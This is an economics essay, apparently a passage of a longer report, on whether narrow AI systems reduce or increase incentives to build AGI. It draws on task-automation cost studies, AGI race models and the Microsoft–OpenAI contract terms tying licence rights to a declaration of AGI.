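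General-purpose models outperformed specialised software on one of the other tasks, in which agents had to arrange calculations on a computer chip to reduce a combined measure of energy and delay. DOSA, a method designed for this problem, averaged 80.2, where lower is better. A single agent running on Google's Gemma model averaged 43.1, and the market of agents running on the same model averaged 39.3. Most of the improvement over DOSA came from using the general-purpose model, although dividing the labour helped a little.

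In every test, the specialists and their rivals in the market ran on the same unchanged language model and differed only in their instructions and permitted tools. The experiment therefore supports Drexler's view that specialised services can compete with an all-purpose agent, at least on one set of finance questions. It did not test whether a specialised model could compete with a general-purpose one.

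## Automating work task by task: what narrow systems cost and what the remaining tasks are worth

A company can use test scores to learn which system does a task better, but not whether the task is worth automating. A narrow system is worth building only if the labour it saves is worth more than the cost of building and running it, and many tasks are too small for that. Those tasks are one possible reason to want a general system. Another is that automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable.

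### The bakery and the camera

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated which visual tasks American businesses would find cheaper to automate. Most earlier studies measured "exposure", meaning whether AI could in principle do a task, and ignored the cost.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. About 6 percent of a baker's work is checking by eye that ingredients have not spoiled. A camera and a trained vision model could do this and save the bakery about $14,000 a year. But they estimate that the engineering for one system would cost $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year in maintenance, or nearly $600,000 a year over a five-year life. A bakery would need more than 200 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering costs alone.

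To extend this to the whole economy, they searched a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks and found 420 that depend on vision. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. The required accuracy determined how much training data a system would need, and therefore a good part of its cost. Then, for firms of different sizes, they compared the cost of a system with the cost of the labour it would replace.

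Visual tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of all pay in the businesses studied. Only 23 percent of that pay went to tasks that a firm could profitably automate with its own system. Changing one cost assumption at a time, such as cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, raised the share to 33 percent at most. Even with free data, free computing power and a small engineering team, it reached only 49 percent. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

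If firms shared systems, with a single system doing a given task for the entire economy, the share worth automating would rise to 88 percent. But Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sellers could reach that scale soon, because firms resist change and keep their data to themselves, and sellers must persuade them one at a time. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team predicted a first wave of automation in tasks where it already justified the cost, then a slower phase that would depend on new business models or much lower costs.

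### What general-purpose models changed

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would start with an existing image model and pay engineers to adapt it to each task. General-purpose models that accept pictures have since made much of this work unnecessary in simple cases. A baker can photograph a tray of eggs and ask whether any look spoiled. At a hypothetical price of one cent per photograph, checking 200 a day would cost $730 a year. The bakery would no longer need a million-dollar engineering project, though it would still have to find out how often the model misses a bad egg.

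Svanberg and colleagues considered this possibility. They agreed that a model that worked without adaptation would cut costs, but thought general-purpose models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. One reason they gave was that much of the necessary data is private. For example, a manufacturer in one of their case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and the developer of a general-purpose model would be unlikely to have pictures of them all. That objection is still reasonable. Their other reason, that progress in general-purpose models seemed to be slowing, looks less convincing after the later results in programming and mathematics, although those results don't measure vision.

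The fixed cost remains, but the developer now pays it and recovers it from customers. The developer of a narrow system for checking eggs can also spread the cost over every bakery in the country, and the 88 percent figure assumes this kind of sharing. But the developer of a general-purpose model spreads the cost over tasks as well as firms. A bakery that already pays for such a model can try it on invoices the next day, without a salesperson persuading it to buy another product.

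*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found an even larger benefit from sharing. It estimated that firms building their own systems could profitably automate work accounting for 10.8 percent of the pay for visual tasks. The figure rose to 96.7 percent if all the firms in an industry group shared a system for each task, and to 99.6 percent with economy-wide sharing. The drop from the earlier 23 percent to 10.8 percent does not show that automation became less attractive, because the follow-up used a different method, which allows for systems that take over only part of a task.

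In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also explain that narrow systems often leave part of a task undone because each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, they estimated that a small model could replace 80 percent of the labour. A model 20 times as large, with four times the data and five times as many training steps, could replace 91 percent. With 500 possible answers, the figures were 35 and 75 percent. Models could therefore replace much less of the visual work of zoologists, who may have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal, than of airport security screeners, who look for a few kinds of object.

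Li and colleagues left out very large models, mainly because they were studying models adapted to one task. They noted that very large models would easily automate tasks of reasonable complexity in full. They also did not model one system that serves many unrelated tasks. Their estimates therefore show how much work narrow systems could automate if firms shared them, but not how those systems would compete with a general-purpose one.

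### Many small tasks

An example with invented figures shows how the number of small tasks affects the motive for generality. All amounts are annual, with the cost of building each system spread over its life. Suppose AI could do 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are worth $100 million each and the other 950 are worth $1 million each. A narrow system costs $5 million per task. A general system costs $2,000 million, plus $0.1 million for each task it does.

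Nobody would build a narrow system for a small task, because it would lose $4 million. Narrow systems for the 50 large tasks cost $250 million and produce $5,000 million of value. The general system does all 1,000 tasks, but its fixed cost is larger than what it gains on the small ones. The table gives the net value in millions of dollars, with the second row showing the case of 9,500 small tasks.

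| Number of small tasks | Narrow systems | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 5,000 − 250 = 4,750 | 5,950 − 2,000 − 100 = 3,850 |
| 9,500 | 5,000 − 250 = 4,750 | 14,500 − 2,000 − 955 = 11,545 |

With 950 small tasks, the general system would be well worth building if there were no alternative, but narrow systems are worth $900 million more, which removes the motive to build it. With 9,500 small tasks, the narrow systems are as good as before, but the general system is worth $6,795 million more, so the motive returns. The two approaches are worth the same at 1,950 small tasks.

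Cheaper narrow systems can again remove the motive to build general AI, but only if their price falls a long way. Cutting the price from $5 million to $1 million per task saves $200 million on the large tasks but still leaves no profit in the small ones. With 9,500 small tasks, narrow systems become the better choice again only if the price falls by about 94 percent, to just under $0.31 million. General-purpose models that write software might help lower the price that far, since engineers accounted for so much of the bakery's bill. But firms would then rely on a general-purpose model to build their narrow systems.

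The example also assumes that the developer can collect the full value of every task. If it could collect only a fifth of the value of the small tasks, the general system would net $3,945 million in the second case, and narrow systems would again net more. Charging thousands of small customers may be hard, although a subscription that covers many tasks makes it easier.

No one has counted the small tasks in the real economy. Svanberg and colleagues found visual tasks that would not justify even a $1,000 system, which is some indirect evidence that there are a great many small tasks. But a system that could do 9,550 tasks need not be AGI. The fixed-cost argument only justifies making a system general enough to do enough tasks to recover the fixed cost, and the hardest tasks may add more to a developer's costs than to its sales.

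### When one task becomes cheap

Tasks often depend on one another, but the example so far gives each task a fixed value regardless of the others. Producing a translated contract, for instance, requires a translation (task A) and a lawyer's check (task B). Suppose each task costs $50, the price equals the total cost, and customers buy a million translated contracts a year.

A narrow system now cuts the cost of translation from $50 to $5. The contract costs $55 instead of $100, and the lawyer's share of the cost rises from 50 to 91 percent. Checking has become the bottleneck, because even free translation would save only another $5.

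How much this increases the reward for automating the check depends on demand. Suppose customers spend the same total amount whatever the price (unit elasticity). Sales then rise by 82 percent, to about 1.82 million contracts. A system that can check a contract for $5 saves $45 on each one, so it would save about $82 million a year, up from $45 million at the old sales level. If customers instead wanted exactly a million contracts at any price, the yearly saving would still be $45 million, even though the lawyer's share of the cost had risen just as much.

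This is the strongest economic case that narrow success raises the value of general AI, but it assumes that the general system's advantage is in task B. The table compares three possible general systems, counting only the savings on contracts that customers already buy.

| What the general system can do | Yearly saving before the narrow system | Yearly saving after it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for $5, but not translate | $45 million | $82 million |
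| Translate for $5 and check for $40 | $55 million | $18 million |
| Translate and check for $5 each | $90 million | $82 million |

In the second row, most of the general system's value came from translation. The narrow system removes that value, and the larger market does not make up for the loss. In the third row, the general system is excellent at both tasks and still loses some of its advantage, because it would have lowered the price of translation by itself.

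A narrow system therefore makes a general one more valuable only if the general one is clearly worse at the narrow system's task. In this example, a general system that can do the checking for $5 becomes more valuable only if using it to translate would have cost more than about $13. AlphaFold and weather-forecasting systems fit this condition. A language model cannot replace them, so a general-purpose research assistant may well become more useful when it can use them. Translation fits less well, because general-purpose models are already good at it.

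### Tasks that multiply

Some products fail completely if one step goes wrong. Michael Kremer modeled such products in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which David Autor applied the idea to automation. If a machine makes one step more reliable, improving the other steps becomes more valuable, because good work on them is less likely to be wasted.

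*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the effect of automation on a worker's time. In its model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, and the quality of each task rises steadily from 0 with no time to 1 with eight hours. The quality of the finished product is the two task qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends four hours on each task, both have a quality of 0.5, and the product has a quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at 0.5, no better than the worker did, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second task and do it perfectly. The product's quality then doubles to 0.5.

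Automating some tasks can raise the standard a general system must meet on the rest, because workers can give those tasks more attention. A system that could do the second task at 0.8 would have improved on the busy worker but would do worse than the one who can now concentrate. The firm might still buy it to save the wage, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, which would make that saving larger.

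*O-Ring Automation* also finds that a firm may have to automate several tasks at once to profit, because the value of automating one task depends on what happens to the others. This result is more favourable to generality, since in that case a system that can do all of those tasks has an advantage over one that does a single task very well.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about work that people do in a sequence. In its model, AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose a report takes five steps, and AI is better than a person at all but the third. If a person does the third step, the work has to pass from the AI to the person and back, so it can be cheaper to let the AI do all five. The paper also reports that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the steps on either side.

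Chaining gives a buyer a reason to want a system that does a whole workflow tolerably well, even if narrow systems are better at particular steps. But such a system may need only a modest range of skills. One that could take an insurance claim from the first email to the payment would capture most of the benefit without any ability in unrelated fields such as chemistry.

### Bottlenecks in the whole economy

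*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes between "bottleneck" and "accessory" work in economic growth. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its value, does too. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is accessory if output can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work remain limited. He suggests that fine dining, literature and academic economics may belong here.

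In the model, people or computers can do any type of work, and the total amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used for that work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every type of work. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

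Given these assumptions, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while automated work grew with the supply of computing power. Each extra unit of the human work would become more valuable until it was worth using computers for it too. Once computers take part in all bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages still end up higher than they were before AGI. Some accessory work may remain entirely human because automating it is not worth the computing power.

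The path to that point matters more for the motive to build AGI. Restrepo's preliminary analysis includes a case in which computing power is plentiful but tasks become automatable one at a time. People whose tasks remain may then earn very high wages for a while because their work proved hard to automate. An employer could save those wages by automating the work, so in this case progress on the easy tasks increases the reward for automating the difficult ones.

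But Restrepo assumes AGI will arrive and does not ask who would pay for it. His definition of AGI also doesn't require a single general system. Each type of work has its own *α*, so thousands of narrow systems that together covered every type of work would qualify, as would Drexler's complete set of services. The model gives a strong reason to automate every bottleneck, but not to use one system for all of them.

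### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, compared two imaginary futures between 2025 and 2045 to estimate what general AI would add. In Tool World, narrow AI systems assist people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and their number can grow quickly as computing power gets cheaper.

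The two worlds differ mainly in what counts as labour. In Tool World, only people produce goods and services, while AI helps researchers find ideas that raise productivity. In Agent World, AI agents also work alongside people in production and research. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as how much computing power an agent needs.

On average, the economy grew by 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth pulled these averages up; the median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 percent. Tool World did better than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, mostly because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

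Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising", since the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. The model also gives narrow AI a very limited role. Its tools can raise a researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent, but they do not directly help a nurse or an accountant produce more. Real narrow systems configure computers, screen tissue samples and fly planes. The model leaves out narrow agents too. Including all these uses and narrow agents would make Tool World grow faster and reduce Agent World's advantage.

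Agent World, by contrast, is based on the generous assumptions that AI agents are safe, that businesses adopt them without disruption, and that an agent can replace a person in any job. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if agents and people needed each other's work, because the human workforce would again limit growth.

The results therefore suggest that removing the limit on labour could be worth a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that better narrow tools make people want to remove it. The gap between the two worlds was best explained by how many agents a given amount of computing power could support, and the quality of the tools was not among the main factors. If the model is roughly right, improving the tools would leave most of the reward for general AI in place. But that reward goes to the whole economy, and a company deciding whether to build AGI would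 count only the part it expected to keep, plus any gain from being first.

### The assumption that decides the sign

Narrow progress lowers the value of a general system if that system's advantage lies mainly in tasks that narrow systems already do. It can raise the value if the advantage lies in tasks that narrow systems leave undone and that output needs. Much of the disagreement between economic models is about how essential those remaining tasks are to output, which economists measure by how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

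*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how far automation spreads when using machines for a task produces data that make the machines better at it. If tasks complement one another, investment goes to those with little data, and automation eventually spreads to all of them. If tasks can replace one another, investment may go to the tasks that already have the most data, which then accumulate still more, and automation could stop at a small set of very productive tasks.

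That second outcome is close to what people hope for when they expect narrow AI to make AGI unnecessary. For example, a company with excellent video calls may send fewer employees on flights and have less reason to pay for an automated pilot. But more video calls probably can't make up for a shortage of food or electricity. Narrow AI seems more likely to satisfy people in entertainment and communication than in the parts of the economy that Restrepo would call bottlenecks.

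People can also relieve a bottleneck by moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, the remaining tasks hold back output less when workers make this move quickly. If translators could retrain as contract lawyers within a month, the price of checking contracts would fall, and so would the reward for automating that work. Retraining usually takes much longer, and people may never be able to supply enough of some kinds of work.

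The economic models also mostly leave out the possibility that another narrow system could remove the bottleneck. Once checking contracts accounts for 91 percent of the cost, a company may pay for a narrow system to check them.

The most important bottleneck may also be one that no AI system can remove. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as machines make it cheap to carry out work, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify the results. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. In that case, a more general system would mainly produce more work for people to check. Yet they expect companies to use such systems anyway. They think many will find it profitable to skip the checking, since the company keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

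## Race models in which narrow AI is a prize on the way to AGI

A company or state may want AGI even if narrow systems do all the work it needs, because it fears what a rival would do with AGI. In economic models of automation, a general system's value comes from the work it does, and what its builder gains by having it first is mostly left out. Economists who study that gain treat AGI development as a race. In some of their models, a racer can also win a smaller prize along the way for building a valuable system that falls short of AGI.

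### A contest in which everyone pays

In an all-pay contest, every entrant pays for its effort and only the winner collects, whereas the losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money. If three companies each spend $4 billion pursuing a $15 billion prize, with equal chances of winning, each expects to win $5 billion on average, so it makes sense to enter even though two of them will lose their whole $4 billion.

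Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race for AGI as a contest of this kind between two teams. Team 1's chance of winning is

*p*₁ = *a*₁*x*₁ / (*b*₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two teams' efforts, *a*₁ is the highest chance that team 1 could reach with its technology, and *b*₁ is the difficulty of the research. Because of *b*₁, a team may fail even if it has no rival. AGI is worth 1 to the winner, and each unit of effort costs team 1 an amount *c*₁ whether it wins or loses.

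Each team in this model maximizes its chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money. A team without a rival therefore adds effort until the cost equals the expected prize, which happens at an effort of *a*/*c* − *b*. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. If a rival is also investing, the team's effort is its own coefficient minus the rival's effort.

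For example, suppose *a* is 0.4 for team 1 and 0.3 for team 2, and both teams have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. The coefficients are then 3 and 2. Team 1 invests 3 and has a 30 percent chance of building AGI. Team 2 stays out, because each unit of effort would cost it 0.1 and bring in less than 0.075.

Only the best-placed team enters, unless two or more have the same coefficient. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will stay small, perhaps half a dozen. But if the leader, team 1, maximises its profit instead of its chance of winning, it invests less, which leaves room for team 2 to enter. In the example, the teams then invest 0.75 and 1.25, and the chance that one of them builds AGI falls to 22.5 percent.

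### What the intermediate prize does

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize, worth *α*, for a team that fails to build AGI but produces something valuable. They have in mind "advanced, but not dominating AIs", which could be narrow systems or general-purpose models that fall short of AGI. The chance of winning only this prize depends on effort in the same way as before, with a ceiling *d* in place of *a*. A team that builds AGI still receives 1 and does not also receive *α*.

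The leading team's effort becomes (*a* + *αd*)/*c* − *b*, which is always larger than before. Suppose the intermediate prize is worth 0.5 and *d* equals *a* for each team. Team 1 now invests 5 instead of 3, and its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to 33 percent. Team 2 still stays out because its coefficient rises only to 3.5. The prize therefore raises the chance of AGI, but only a little, because team 1 was already fairly close to its ceiling of 40 percent.

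Naudé and Dimitri's formula for the chance of AGI would give 50 percent here, which is impossible with a ceiling of 40 percent, because it counts the value of the intermediate prize as if it were an extra chance of AGI. The mistake affects the size of the increase but not its direction.

The narrow AI prize raises effort, even though it makes AGI less of an improvement, because the same research gives the team a chance at both prizes and it has to race to win either. With the narrow prize, AGI is worth only 0.5 more than the next best outcome, compared with 1 more than failure without it.

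The outcome changes if both teams already have the narrow system. Each then keeps 0.5 without racing, and AGI would add only another 0.5. Naudé and Dimitri do not consider this case, but their equations give the figures in the last row.

| Situation | Team 1's effort | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow system | 3 | 30% |
| Narrow system worth 0.5, still to be won | 5 | 33% |
| Narrow system worth 0.5, which both teams already have | 1 | 20% |

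Narrow progress can therefore raise or lower effort towards AGI. A company has less motive to build AGI if it already sells narrow systems, but more if research towards AGI would also produce narrow systems it hopes to sell next year. Total effort falls only if every team that might enter the race already has the narrow system. If only team 1 had it, team 2 would take team 1's place in the race and invest 2, which also gives a 20 percent chance of AGI.

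An intermediate prize can start a race that nobody would otherwise enter. If effort cost 0.5 per unit instead of 0.1, neither team would invest without the prize, but with it team 1 would invest 0.2 and have about a 7 percent chance of building AGI. Most investors turned DeepMind down in 2010, when it had no product, and the prospect of one well short of AGI might have changed some of their minds.

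The prize also increases effort if team 1 maximises profit, raising the two teams' combined effort from 2 to 3.5 and the chance of AGI from 22.5 to about 26 percent. Naudé and Dimitri write that an intermediate prize brings in more competitors, but their proof does not support this. In their main model, only one team enters even with the prize, unless teams are tied.

The assumption that one kind of effort serves both prizes is more doubtful. It is roughly true of general-purpose models, because a company can sell its latest model and also build on it. It is less true of a system like AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind designed around knowledge of proteins. Products and research can also compete for resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that AI companies serve customers and do research on the same chips. A company with a very popular product may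 have to take chips away from research, at least until it can buy more.

Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments offer intermediate prizes, for instance by buying advanced AI systems that meet safety requirements. They hope these prizes would improve research quality and limit the number of teams, but accept that they would also make AGI more likely, and so make public control more urgent. They also propose a tax on AGI that rises with how dangerous it is. In the example, a 50 percent tax would cut team 1's effort from 3 to 1, the same reduction as when both teams already have the narrow system. A government that wanted to weaken the motive for AGI would do better with the tax, or with prizes for narrow research that does not also advance AGI.

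### Racing despite an expected loss

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams never enter a race they expect to lose money on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why a player might race even though it expects the result to be harmful, including to itself.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. AGI is safe with probability *π*, in which case the leader gains its value *V*. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost *I*. If the follower gets no share of the value, the expected payoffs are

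Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose *V* is 100, *D* is 500, *I* is 10 and AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but a player who is sure the other will deploy it expects to lose 70 less by going first. Doubling *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, raises the expected losses to 130 and 200, so the difference is still 70. The danger doesn't affect the choice because both players bear it equally, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

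Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players race despite an expected loss. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. Below 12.5, AGI is not worth the investment even to beat a rival, and above 137.5 the leader expects a gain. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the upper limit rises to 262.5.

All this assumes that the rival will deploy AGI anyway. If one player's restraint could persuade the other to hold back, that player's choice would be between a loss of 30 and no loss. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan treats the race as already under way, so the result is a good description of players who have given up on agreement, but weak evidence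 that agreement is impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might come to think this way and accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed worse.

Tan counts large language models as narrow AI and describes narrow AI as easier to contain than AGI. Tan's AGI can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed, can improve itself, and leaves the second player with almost nothing. But the equations have no term for narrow AI, so the model cannot show directly whether better narrow systems would slow the race.

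Narrow systems might still weaken the motive for AGI by reducing the loss from coming second. Tan's model includes the share of AGI's value that the follower keeps, and Tan proposes raising that share through profit-sharing agreements. In the example, going first stops being worthwhile once the follower would keep about 44 percent. Narrow systems could have a similar effect if they helped the loser protect its markets or defend itself, even if they did nothing to meet demand for services.

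### A chance of decisive power

Eric Drexler argued that AI services would leave people little practical reason to build AGI agents, and that responsible actors could use the services to prepare strong defences before such agents appeared. Rohin Shah summarised Drexler's report in a January 2019 post listed on the *AI Services (CAIS)* topic page of LessWrong, a discussion forum. A commenter on the post asked where the time for these preparations would come from, since someone could connect the services into an AGI, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. The commenter thought that if building AGI quickly offered a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready, many people would find that motive compelling by itself.

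Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that AGI offered such a chance, because it would not be much more capable than the services combined. The commenter replied that Drexler would then not have needed to discuss special defences against AGI at such length. Shah suggested that the agents might arrive later because nobody knew how to train a system to plan over very long periods. But he agreed that this was an important disagreement, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

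The objection is good because power is relative. If two rival states can buy the same services, neither gains an advantage, however good the services are. A small chance of a decisive advantage can also be worth a lot. If a state values such an advantage at $10 trillion, a 1 percent chance of it is worth $100 billion, and better services for hospitals or farms would not reduce that figure.

Better defences could reduce it, though, and so could narrow systems that a state keeps to itself. If only one state had an excellent program for finding flaws in its rivals' software, it might get much of the advantage it wanted without AGI. The objection is strongest if AGI would easily defeat someone with the best narrow systems, but neither the commenter nor Shah could establish that it would.

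### Companies in a race without a finish line

Naudé and Dimitri's contest and Tan's game both end with a single decisive event. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says policymakers in Washington similarly believe that the first country to reach AGI will have a permanent advantage. He accepts that the competition with China is real but thinks this belief needs closer examination.

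In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Advancing the technology adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing adds no further risk and can keep selling what it has already built.

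Existing products can make a firm more cautious in this model because they give it more to lose. If its rival has stopped, a firm should continue development only while the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added chance of disaster. Suppose another year of development would add $4 billion to annual profits and carry a 10 percent chance of disaster. A firm that earns $20 billion a year would continue, because its profits would rise by 20 percent, but a firm that earns $80 billion would stop, because its profits would rise by only 5 percent. The intermediate prize had the opposite effect in Naudé and Dimitri's contest, where the team still had to win it. However, a better model might also bring a larger company more new sales, and then its size would not make it more cautious.

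Most race models also assume that firms know more than real companies do. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, each team knows the value of the prize and its rival's strength. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) relaxes part of this assumption by having a firm's internal progress become visible and profitable only after a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing forever is not a stable outcome if a firm quickly sees that its rival has stopped, but it can be if the firm finds out too slowly. When the risk is high, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both expressed this preference in January 2026.

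The leading AI companies behaved more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms than like entrants in a contest with one prize. The lead changed often in 2025 and 2026, and companies that fell behind kept selling products and could use the revenue to catch up. Google, for example, moved senior researchers to coding tools after OpenAI and Anthropic had gained an advantage there. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models this as a simple game in which two companies earn something in every round and the one that has made more progress at the end wins a much larger prize, while the loser keeps what it has already earned.

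The range of competitors is also a poor fit for a single-prize contest. In 2018 Naudé and Dimitri predicted a small field of competitors, citing patent figures dominated by Amazon, IBM and Google. According to Gan, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House agreement on AI safety in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The field was still small, but only Google was on both lists, so the best-placed companies of 2018 had not kept others out.

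Frequent changes of lead show that being ahead has not yet given any company a lasting advantage. The race could still have a finish line, because the lead can change many times before the end. If companies expect that no lead will last, they have less to fear from coming second, and the revenue from the next model becomes a larger part of the reason to build it.

Separating the two motives would require a model that includes both product revenue and a final prize, and uses figures from real companies. Gan's model comes close in some respects. It has three competing laboratories, and the prize can be split among them. In its main example, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a rule that binds them all. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the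 difference. But Gan set the strength of that competition to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, and left customer revenue out of their payoffs. The example shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain that speed, but not how much of the companies' actual effort comes from rivalry and how much from expected product sales.

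## The Microsoft and OpenAI contracts: AGI as a term of investment

Race models rarely use figures from real companies, but an investor's contract shows what the investor agreed to pay for. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose some or all of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. Who would collect a great deal of money therefore depended on a disputed concept, and the two companies kept changing the terms until they stopped using the concept.

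### A licence for everything short of AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its mission published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that beats every radiologist at reading X-rays does not qualify, because it does only one kind of work. But "most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most pay, and it is unclear from the definition whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the standard as doing most valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, which is much easier to meet because it leaves out physical work such as plumbing and bricklaying.

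Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of the deal from that July. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that the most obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but this would have meant changing its focus. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would sell them. Spillover was a deliberate business plan, because OpenAI meant to pay for AGI with whatever it invented on the way.

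The licence excluded AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved it. Microsoft probably gave up little by accepting these terms in 2019, when OpenAI had no product and few people expected AGI soon.

### AGI as $100 billion of profit

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported a very different test, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an unpublished agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Willison quotes a figure of about $100 billion for those profits.

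The test makes commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors everything it had promised them. But it has little to do with intelligence, since a company could pass with a few excellent narrow systems. A machine with the full range of human ability could also fail if competition kept its prices low. The test left the timing open to dispute too, because OpenAI needed only systems capable of earning the profits. Somebody would have to forecast those earnings, and Microsoft and OpenAI had strong reasons to forecast differently.

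According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Since the companies never published the agreement, it is unclear how much the profit test limited OpenAI's discretion.

Microsoft had a chance to improve its position in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval and could lose up to $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI (2025) announced the resulting agreement on 28 October. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever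 came first.

Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by then, also received a stake of about 27 percent and permission to pursue AGI without OpenAI. The announcement did not specify the definition the panel would apply or who would choose its members.

### What the date was worth

An early declaration of AGI would have favoured OpenAI. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. If that share came to $6 billion a year, verification two years sooner would save OpenAI $12 billion. As a 27 percent shareholder, Microsoft would recover about $3.2 billion of that, leaving it about $8.8 billion worse off. OpenAI would also gain the right to sell access to its models through Microsoft's competitors.

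The longer the declaration took, the longer Microsoft kept its payments and exclusive rights. OpenAI risked still owing Microsoft a share of the revenue after building a system it regarded as AGI. It also risked its reputation if the panel rejected its declaration. The terms gave Microsoft a reason to argue that OpenAI's best models fell short of AGI, even as it sold them to customers as remarkably capable. OpenAI had a reason to set a low standard for AGI, at least in private negotiations.

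The uncertainty was costly even if OpenAI never intended to declare AGI early. Suppose Microsoft expected a licence to earn $5 billion a year for six years, or $30 billion in all. If it saw an even chance that the licence would end after two years, the expected total would fall to $20 billion. Microsoft would then pay up to $10 billion less for the licence, and OpenAI would have gained nothing from the clause in return. Other potential investors in OpenAI had a similar problem, because they could not know how long Microsoft would keep taking a share of the revenue. A more precise definition of AGI would have helped both companies, but each would have wanted a different one.

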